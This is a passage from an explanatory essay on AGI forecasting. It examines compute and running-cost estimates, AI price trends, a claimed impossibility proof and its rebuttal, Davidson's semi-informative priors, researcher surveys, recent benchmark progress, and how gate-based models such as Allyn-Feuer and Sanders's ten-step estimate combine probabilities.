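The contributions add up to 15.6%, which they round to 16%. Nearly two thirds comes from the first row, so the result depends heavily on the 10% they give to requirements at the bottom of their range.

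The grid is also coarse. Several combinations cost exactly $25, for example when AGI needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and chips improve tenfold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count these as failures. Counting them as successes would add about ten percentage points, for a total of 26%. A finer grid would presumably give a total in between.

Cotra assumed that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought that this much compute was more likely than not to be enough. If so, a single chip can run the equivalent of one person. On 2023 hardware this costs $2.50 an hour, a tenth of the limit. One way to redo the whole estimate on this basis is to shift the distribution of compute requirements down by five orders of magnitude and keep its width. Five of the ten possibilities then meet the limit without any improvement in chips, which contributes 50%, and the next four contribute the same 15.6% as before, for a total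 of 66%. This is well short of certainty because the distribution still includes the possibility that AGI needs thousands of times more compute than a brain.

This change would quadruple Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's final estimate of 0.4%, even if every other step stayed the same. Most of the other steps wouldn't get harder, and producing enough chips would get much easier.

### Running many copies

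According to a common argument, anyone who can train AGI can also run many copies of it. Training requires an enormous cluster of chips, which the developer can use to run the model once training ends. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP that lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, needs a cluster that does 10²³ FLOP/s. If each copy takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that cluster can run 100 million of them. Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI (2026) make a related claim that the hardware now under construction across the industry could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

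But if each copy takes 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same cluster runs only 1,000. The argument also doesn't make any copy cheaper. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip, the cluster has 100 million chips and rents for $250 million an hour, which again comes to $2.50 per copy in the first case and $250,000 in the second. The argument does imply that if AGI turns out to be cheap to run, its developer will have the hardware for a huge workforce on the day the training ends, without waiting for more factories and power stations.

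The number of copies the training cluster could run is roughly the model's training experience divided by the length of the run. One hundred million copies over four months implies about 30 million years of experience. If a model learned as efficiently as a person, from 30 years of experience over the same four months, the cluster could run about 100 copies, whatever the brain's FLOP/s. The argument is strongest for people who think machines will learn much less efficiently than humans, and weak for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who expect a training run closer to a human lifetime.

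Running more copies of a model also doesn't substitute for a more capable one. Tadepalli treats AI research as a set of tasks that copies of a model perform on a fixed stock of chips. Teaching the model new kinds of task only divides the same computation among more tasks, while making it more efficient has the same effect as adding workers. He considers it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If he is right, 100 million copies of a mediocre researcher might achieve less than one would expect from their number.

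Long reasoning weakens the argument further. Many current models write out thousands of words of working before they answer, and every word takes computation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, estimates that over seven years the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of times a model runs in each task grew about 100,000-fold. Developers have offset some of this growth with more efficient methods. In his summary for *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to applying much more compute each time somebody uses the model.

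If reasoning makes each copy use 100 times as much compute, the cluster can run one million copies instead of 100 million, and the hourly cost of each rises from $2.50 to $250. If it takes 100,000 times as much, the cluster is back to 1,000 copies, as if the estimate of the brain's compute had been 100,000 times too low. So a low brain estimate doesn't guarantee a cheap worker, because the first systems to do a job may do it by reasoning for an extremely long time.

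Ord's 100,000-fold figure overstates the problem, though, because the tasks grew as well. Models went from tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take a few hours, which is several thousand times longer, so the number of model runs per hour of human work rose only about thirtyfold. A developer can also choose how much reasoning each copy does, so the cluster that can run a million copies with long reasoning can still run 100 million with little.

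### Prices per token and per task

All of these calculations rest on a guess about how much compute AGI needs. Companies already sell the work of less capable systems, and their prices are a useful check. They charge by the token, whereas an employer cares about the cost of getting an hour's work done. The two are connected by

cost per hour of human work = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ (success rate × human hours per task).

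This version of the formula assumes that spotting failures costs nothing. Its parts change at different rates, so studies of AI prices can seem to contradict each other even when they are all accurate.

The price per token has fallen sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price for models of equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

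*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers January 2025 to July 2026, reports a much slower decline. List prices of existing models fell only 7% a year. At a constant level of capability, prices fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), entirely because better models entered the market at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Zhu's index fell during 2025 but not in the first seven months of 2026.

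Even an accurate token price is a poor guide to what a task costs. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), AI agents answer questions from an archive of scanned financial records. Google's Gemini 4 Argon costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it averaged $2.45 per attempt, compared with $1.56 for Claude. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the same basic token prices as Argon and averaged $0.62. Argon wrote nearly six times as much as Sol. It also took in over 900,000 tokens per attempt at full price, while the other two reread almost everything from a cache, at a twentieth of the price.

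Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They find that a fixed score gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, a figure that includes any change in the number of tokens. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their data on software engineering are so thin that the 90% interval includes no fall at all. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, fits the general pattern. The open model Qwen3.5 beat GPT-4's score from two years earlier and cost about a hundredth as much to run, which is a tenfold fall a year.

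Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. In their example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending. Each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders, so the exact rate of increase is very uncertain.

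The evidence on the cost per completed task is mixed. Emberson and Roodman (2026), whose work Zhu cites, estimate that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's own data don't establish any fall at constant quality, and all twelve of his intervals include zero. His result only weakly contradicts theirs, because he had just one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His series also includes only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

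The difference between a 13-fold and a 40% annual fall in price is harder to explain. Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to complete a task across all models and reasoning settings, while Zhu's index tracks the typical relationship between price and capability. A careful buyer should do better than the typical listing, but even the cheapest listings above a fixed level of capability fell only 37% to 57% a year in Zhu's data. Some of the gap probably comes from the dates, since Zhu's index leaves out the very steep falls of 2023 and 2024.

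A forecast depends heavily on the choice of measure. This table applies each rate to the most expensive case in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation, in which the cost has to fall from $2.5 million an hour to $25.

| What the buyer gets | Yearly change in price | Time for a 100,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | 7% fall | About 160 years |
| A token of the same capability | 40% fall | 23 years |
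| The same benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold fall | 5 to 7 years |
| The same task, done in the cheapest way | 13-fold fall | Under 5 years |
| The best score available | 3- to 18-fold rise | Never |

Counting from 2023, the cost would fall to $25 in 2046 at the rate in the second row, just too late for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's deadline, and by 2030 at the rate in the third. None of these trends is likely to hold over five orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured them on a system like the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have in mind.

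The first AGI will by definition be the best system available, so the last row describes prices leading up to it, and the rows above describe prices afterwards. AGI will therefore probably be possible for some time before it is cheap. If it first appears at $350 an hour and the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it will reach $25 in 14 to 20 months. If the price falls by only 40% a year, that will take about five years.

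### Against a human wage

Researchers usually estimate what the same work costs when people do it by multiplying hours by pay. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test built from companies' real tasks, multiplies the hours a qualified person would need by the hourly wage, which it raises by 30% for American workers to cover health insurance, pensions and holidays. An American worker paid $25 an hour therefore costs $32.50 an hour. A language model first estimates the hours and human experts correct the estimate, so the accuracy of these figures depends on how well the experts judge how long tasks take.

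Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart that plots the length of the software tasks an agent can complete against the money spent. He divided the cost of a task at the limit of the agent's ability, where it succeeds half the time, by the hours a person would need to do it. On this chart, a human engineer costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour and xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour.

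The agents became much more expensive on tasks near their limits. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, nearly three times the price of the engineer, and had a 50% chance of failure. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were partly estimates and may be several times too high. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the dollar figures are out of date, but the steep rise near the limit will probably hold for longer.

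These prices also give a rough idea of the compute involved. At $2.50 per chip-hour, GPT-5's $13 to $120 would rent 5 to 48 chips, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The true figure is lower if the price includes a profit and higher if OpenAI was selling at a loss. Either way, it is thousands of times lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain and is within the first two rows of their table. They could reasonably answer that two-hour software tasks are among the easiest work to automate and that the rest will need far more compute. Still, the work that machines can already do has required much less compute than they estimate a brain uses, and needing much less compute than a brain was the only route to cheap AGI that they took seriously.

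The comparison with an hourly wage assumes that a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task. A commenter in *The Scaling Sequence Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* doubts this. A company might well pay more for an agent that can finish a month's project alone than for one that needs a person to divide the project into hundreds of pieces. The agent's hourly cost could then rise without making it a worse buy.

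The most direct comparison with human workers is in *Buildrix* (2026), where agents and engineers did the same eight building-engineering tasks. An agent's run took 9 minutes and cost $0.58 on average. The engineers reported spending 8 to 160 working hours on each task. Even at $25 an hour, the shortest task would cost $200. But the agents succeeded only 79% of the time, while the engineers always did, so the agents' average cost per success was $0.73 if spotting the failures costs nothing.

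Solving a few more tasks can cost much more per task than solving the first ones. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 of 75 healthcare tasks for $136, or $3.58 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43 for $354, so the five extra successes cost about $44 each. That is still cheap for an hour of professional work, but neither model could do the remaining 32 tasks, so those have no meaningful price per success.

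Spotting failures also costs money. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found that the largest cost of using agents was human labour, which isn't metered, and the smallest was electricity. To get comparable results, the researchers first had to write a checking program and set fixed criteria for each new type of task. A business that repeats one kind of task thousands of times could spread the cost of that work across all of them, but one whose tasks are all different would have to redo the work for each task.

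Suppose an engineer paid $60 an hour needs one hour to check each result from *Buildrix* (both figures are invented). The cost per success is then ($0.58 + $60) ÷ 0.79, or about $77, and the engineer's time accounts for 99% of it. This is still far less than the $480 it would cost for the engineer to do the work in eight hours. Per success, halving the price of tokens would save 37 cents, an agent that always succeeded would save $16, and an agent whose work needed no checking would save nearly all of the $77.

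## Whether a workable design can be found

A developer with enough money, chips and electricity still has to know what to build. Some people think no machine could do what human minds do. Others accept that one could, but don't expect researchers to find the design by the date in a forecast. A third group expects researchers to find one, but thinks it will be very different from a larger version of today's systems. This last view is compatible with a high probability of AGI by 2070, since researchers would have more than forty years to find the alternative.

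### What the brain proves

The human brain already does all the cognitive work that AGI would have to do, and it is a physical object that grew by physical processes, so no law of nature can forbid such an object. To conclude that a computer could do the same work, one must also assume that thinking is a form of computation, or at least that a computer can imitate it closely enough. The build condition doesn't require a computer to understand or experience anything, which some philosophers argue it never could. A machine that does a chemist's work as well as a chemist meets the condition even if it isn't conscious.

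The brain is also evidence that a search can find a design without anyone understanding it, because evolution found one. It is weak evidence about how soon people will do the same.

### A claimed proof that machines can't learn it

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation and that human-like AI is therefore possible in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can build one by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

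They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The learning method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

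This is a very low bar. Suppose a situation takes 100 bits to describe and people might take any of 4 of 1,024 possible actions. A random choice is human-like 0.39% of the time. If the required margin over chance is 1/n² (here 1/100², or 0.01 percentage points), a program passes by making a human-like choice about 0.40% of the time.

Even so, van Rooij and colleagues argue that the task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n and soon becomes astronomical. Like most results of this kind, theirs relies on a standard but unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Their proof uses a result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. Someone receives pairs of x and y and is told that either a short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Hirahara showed that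 finding out which is true is intractable. But a learning method good enough for Dr Ingenia would make it easy, because one could give the method the pairs, test the resulting program on new pairs and see whether it beats guessing. They conclude that no such method can exist.

If the proof worked, today's systems would be what van Rooij and colleagues call "decoys", which must behave wrongly in exponentially many situations. They also argue that a mind could not be built one ability at a time, because combining the abilities would be intractable.

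Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the proof's error to the examples used for learning. Hirahara's result covers pairs from any source that a computer can efficiently sample, including sources that scramble their output like a secret code. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a great deal of structure, as when chess players follow the rules of chess. A method could learn very well from people but fail on scrambled data. It then wouldn't solve Hirahara's problem, so there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that no method can learn everything from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

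Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof contains no mathematical description of human behaviour, so every step still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "ImageNet labels". The proof would then show that machines can't learn to label the photographs, which they did in 2012. It would also show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

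The same error undermines the claim that building real AI must be harder than Dr Ingenia's task. The task assumes perfect data, which makes it easier than building real AI, but it also requires a method that works for every possible source of data, which makes it harder. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

To repair the proof, someone would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method good at some problems and bad at others. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. Another option is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably impossible to learn. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. Another person couldn't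 either, though, so it's hard to see why AGI would need to.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against this proof. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and it might still turn out to be intractable for some other reason. Children give us reason to doubt that, since they learn to behave like people from a few years of experience, with help from whatever evolution built in. The theorem also has a different target from most forecasts, which require AGI only to do the work well, even if it does so in ways no human would.

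### Forecasting from years of failure

The remaining question is when somebody might find a design. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to answer it using almost no information about AI. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and that costs no more than a human would. He then imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began with a meeting at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI hasn't arrived.

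He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036. The trouble is that it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Ambitious research projects don't go like that. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point:

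chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v).

The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial, and n is the number of failures so far. The higher the number of "virtual successes", v, the less each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower the chance of success on the next trial to 1/150 when v is 1, 1/600 when v is 0.1 and 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson considers the last two changes unreasonable and mostly sets v to 1.

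The first-trial probability matters much more, and he estimates it by comparing AGI with other things:

- Scientific fields often achieve their ambitious goals. Eleven examples took a median of 75 years, though a list of successes is obviously a biased sample. Davidson thinks this suggests a figure between 1/300 and 1/50.
- Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggests less than 1/130.
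- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1/170 a year, but proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The forecaster must also decide when serious attempts began. Davidson prefers 1956, but one could choose 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, or 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. The table gives the probability of AGI by 2036 for each choice.

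| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The start date makes little difference in the bottom row, because somebody who expected the work to take a thousand years learns little from a few decades of failure.

If the first-trial probability is 1/300 and 64 years have passed without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. Five more years without AGI, through the end of 2025, lower this to 1/369. The chance that the eleven years from 2026 to 2036 also pass without AGI is 368/379, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 2.9%, down from 4.2%. Almost all of that drop comes from having fewer years left.

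Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of research done, or in the compute used for the largest training run. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contain many more trials than the calendar suggests, and his central estimates rise to 8% and 15%. After weighting the different versions and setting aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he arrives at about 8% by 2036. Other inputs he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%. (Readers who check this against Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) will find a first-trial probability of 4%, which is actually the calendar-year result for 2036.)

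A commenter on the forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the whole approach "useless" because AI research never had a clear first trial whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. This is a fair complaint about the most important input. But anyone who says that AGI is far off because researchers have failed for seventy years is already using a version of this method, and Davidson's formula shows that those failures are weak evidence. In his framework, a probability below about 5% has to come mainly from believing, before any research began, that AGI would take centuries or millennia.

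The method leaves out how AI works, how close it has come to AGI and how quickly it is improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Now the omission probably makes them too low. His isolated forecaster would have heard nothing about GPT-3 or anything since, and would treat 2026 as one more failed year. The method also assumes the same chance of success in every trial, though Davidson found that models with several steps gave similar results after a few decades. It also spreads probability too evenly to express a belief such as "probably between 2050 and 2070".

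Extending the calendar-year version of Davidson's estimate to 2043 gives about 6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very sceptical about AGI by that date, but they give a 60% chance that somebody will invent the algorithms. Davidson sets a higher bar because he includes the price, but much of the difference probably arises because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider what machines can already do.

### What researchers expect of current methods

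The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and only 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. People at the companies that train the largest models were probably a small minority. Respondents could skip topics, and only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If the AGI question had a similar response rate, the 76% figure is based on about 260 people's answers.

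Some other answers help explain the doubt. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. Language models learn mostly from examples, so people with this view would expect scaling to fall short.

It is easy to read too much into this result. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, replaces "current approaches" with "language models". "Scaling" is also ambiguous, because developers have never just made the same model larger, but have also added new kinds of training, longer reasoning and tools. A respondent who thought AGI would need several more such additions could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI within ten years.

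The fact that 76% said "unlikely" also doesn't mean that the group gives scaling a 24% chance. If the doubters meant 15% on average and everyone else meant 60% (both invented figures), the group's average would be about 26%. A stricter reading of "very unlikely" would lower that average.

### What current methods have done since

The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before most of the evidence that now bears on the survey's question appeared. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, from 2023, a task length of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's is at least 16 hours, over 270 times as long. Developers achieved this increase with language models and post-training, roughly what the survey's respondents would have understood by "current approaches". However, METR's longest tasks are about the length at which the measurements start to matter most for AGI.

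Within months, AI systems have gone from very low to nearly perfect scores on tests designed to be very hard. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long histories, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from QbitAI, reports that the top score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected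 some problems and removed others in between.

Work without an answer key is better evidence, because a model can't have seen the answers in training. Genewein and colleagues list several examples from 2026. AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. A computer can check much of this work, for instance by running the translated program or verifying a formal proof, and this makes the work easier to do and to train models for.

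Models have done worse where only people can judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and better models have come out since.

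Anthropic's measurements from its own research are more favourable. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude does that work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also needed human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

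Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make people with long timelines reconsider. One is AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The translated program comes close to the first, depending on how much help the AI had. Anthropic's 26% is about halfway to the second, if "leads" means the same as "substantially automates" and one company's rating of itself is good enough.

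Two well-known researchers remain doubtful. Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world works, and that text alone can't teach them this. Fast progress on mathematics and code doesn't answer his objection, though a model that learned physical work just as quickly would. Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. That is slower than AI companies expect, but it would still satisfy the build condition well before Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's deadline of 2043. If LeCun is right, AGI only requires a different design, so his objection weighs much more against AGI by 2030 than against AGI by 2070.

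### Turning the evidence into a probability

An analyst can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if current methods suffice ÷ chance of the evidence if they don't).

Suppose the analyst starts with a 25% chance that current methods suffice, or odds of 1 to 3, which is close to the invented average for the AAAI survey. The analyst then learns that models solved several very hard benchmarks within months. The chance of seeing this might be, say, 95% if current methods lead to AGI and 80% if they don't. The ratio of these two chances is about 1.19, so the probability that current methods suffice rises only from 25% to 28%.

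The 80% is high because of how people make and use benchmarks. Benchmark makers mostly choose tasks that a computer can score, which are also the tasks that developers can most easily train on. Test questions also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models get close to the maximum score. This has happened many times without the field reaching AGI, so another saturated benchmark is roughly what anyone should have expected.

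An analyst who counts each benchmark separately could badly overestimate the probability. Ten successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise it from 25% to 65% if they were independent. But the same few models solved all ten with the same training methods, so the successes are not independent. If the ten scores mostly measure one underlying ability, the probability should still be not far above 28%.

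An analyst can learn more from open-ended research, but mainly if the models succeed at it. Suppose that today's models have a 20% chance of producing research that experts accept if current methods are on course for AGI, and a 5% chance if they aren't. A success would then raise the probability that current methods are on course from 25% to 57%. A failure would lower it only to 22%, because today's models would usually fail even if the methods were on course. With these figures, the failure that Kirgis and colleagues found exactly offsets the benchmark record, and the probability returns to 25%.

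All of these figures are invented, and real analysts have little to base theirs on. As Sarma and colleagues point out, no forecasts of AGI have come true or failed in a way that would let forecasters check their judgement. Much of the disagreement is about how surprising the benchmark record would be if current methods could not lead to AGI. Someone who thinks the record would have had a 30% chance in that case, rather than 80%, should move from 25% to 51% on the same evidence. That person may remember how confidently people said in 2020 that predicting text would never lead to original mathematics, while the sceptic remembers that people once expected a machine that could beat the world chess champion to be intelligent in other ways too.

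## Combining the requirements into one probability

An analyst who has estimated the chances of finding a design, training it, supplying the chips and running it cheaply still needs a rule for joining these estimates. Most models do this with two kinds of gate. An AND gate opens only if all its requirements hold, as when a system needs both hardware and software. An OR gate opens if at least one route works, as when either deep learning or a simulated brain could lead to AGI. In symbols,

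P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = 1 − P(neither A nor B).

If A and B are independent and each has a 30% chance, the AND gate gives 9% and the OR gate gives 51%, so the choice of gate can matter more than the estimates that go into it. Gates can also combine dates. An AND gate is satisfied when the last requirement is met, and an OR gate is satisfied when the first route succeeds.

### Several routes to one machine

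The MTAIR team built its 2021 model of paths to HLMI almost entirely from such gates. It starts with the compute available to a project in each year:

compute available = project budget ÷ cost per unit of compute.

The cost falls at the pace of Moore's law (the long-running improvement in silicon chips) until that trend ends, and then at a new, uncertain rate, with some chance each year that progress stops. The budget starts from the most expensive AI project of 2021 and grows at the recent steep rate for some years. It then grows with world GDP, unless companies race each other or a government starts a project on the scale of Apollo. The diagram can't contain loops, so it leaves out feedback such as early AI raising GDP and therefore the budget.

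The team then lists the routes by which this compute might produce HLMI.

| Route | Hardware it needs | What else has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | The evolution anchor, adjusted | An environment that selects for general intelligence |
| Current deep learning with ordinary advances | A weighted mix of five anchors, reduced by algorithmic progress | Enough data of the right kind |
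| Hybrid of statistical and symbolic methods | The deep-learning requirement times a correction factor | Symbolic methods and suitable data |
| Cognitive science | The lifetime anchor | An understanding of how human minds learn |
| Brain emulation or simulation | Depends on how finely the model must copy the brain | Brain scanning, neuroscience, a simulated or robotic body, and public acceptance |
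| Neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's low-level processes | The lifetime anchor | The relevant neuroscience |
| Other methods | Not specified | A new idea, and then its success |

Four of the five anchors come from Cotra, and the fifth extends the trend of deep learning's benchmark results. The team multiplies the evolution anchor's total by a factor for luck, which depends on how many Earth-like planets evolve nothing more complex than something like a jellyfish for each one that evolves engineers. It then divides by a factor for how much faster human engineers could run the process. For "other methods", the team counts six proposed routes in the 65 years since 1956 and infers a 9% chance of a new one each year.

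Each route succeeds when both its hardware and everything else are ready, and the earliest success sets the date:

date of HLMI = earliest, over all routes, of the later of (hardware date, software date).

Suppose deep learning has its hardware in 2034 and its data in 2038, cognitive science has its hardware in 2030 and its theory in 2055, and brain emulation is ready in 2070 (all invented dates). The model then puts HLMI in 2038. Getting the data five years sooner would bring HLMI forward to 2034, when the deep-learning hardware arrives. Getting the theory of the mind ten years sooner would not change the HLMI date.

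The team warns that both gates bias the answer when the estimates contain errors. An AND gate tends to pick out a requirement the analyst has dated too late, and an OR gate tends to pick out a route the analyst has dated too early. For example, suppose every requirement will be met in 2040, and the analyst's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of ten years. With one route and two requirements, the analyst's answer is nearly six years too late on average. With two such routes it is about one year too late, and with six it is nearly five years too early.

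The MTAIR team didn't know which bias was larger in its model, so it corrected for neither. The example suggests that the bias towards early dates would be larger with this many routes, but the real routes share many of their hardware estimates. If the estimate of the brain's compute is wrong, the dates for several routes shift together, and the earliest date is less likely to be early by chance.

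The team forecasts the date of HLMI by taking a weighted average of the result from the gates and two other forecasts. One compares HLMI with other ambitious projects, much as Davidson did, and the other extends trends in automation. If the gates gave a 60% chance of HLMI by 2050, the comparison 15% and the trends 45%, weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter would give 45%. Averaging makes sense here because all three methods estimate the probability of the same event. An OR gate would treat each method as a separate way to build HLMI.

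As of 2021, the team had mostly finished the model's structure but had filled in few of the numbers. The model is therefore more useful for showing what depends on what than for estimating a probability.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a very simple structure. They list ten things that must all happen by 2043, estimate the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities.

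| Requirement | Probability, given those above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
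| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five rows, which are the build requirements, multiply to 1.1%. The other five, which include war, regulation and pandemics, multiply to 38%, so they lower the answer by a factor of less than three. Regulation and AI-caused delay arguably don't belong in the build condition, because they affect whether people go ahead, not whether they could. A war that destroyed the chip factories would belong in it. Leaving out only regulation and AI-caused delay gives about 0.6%.

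The 60% estimate for algorithms depends largely on tasks that engineers found unexpectedly hard: walking, simulating a worm, driving and reading medical scans. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. By their grading, 27 had proved too optimistic and the other four had not yet come due. This is good evidence that impressive demonstrations mislead people about when a reliable product will follow, but weaker evidence about algorithms, because a car company also has to satisfy regulators and gather data from real roads.

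Learning speed has its own row because AGI would need time to learn its jobs. If the algorithms arrived in 2038, developers would have only about five years to train machines for nearly every human task, and some skills depend on slow feedback from the real world. In the online discussion of the essay, Sanders gave the example of a swimming instructor, who can't practise on a million simulated children. A commenter replied that developers could run thousands of copies in parallel and share what each one learns.

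The derailment figures are the chances that a disaster causes AGI to miss the deadline, so they are lower than the chances of the disasters themselves. For example, a severe depression every 200 years implies about a 10% chance of one in 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043, so the chance of derailment is about 5%, which leaves the 95% in the table.

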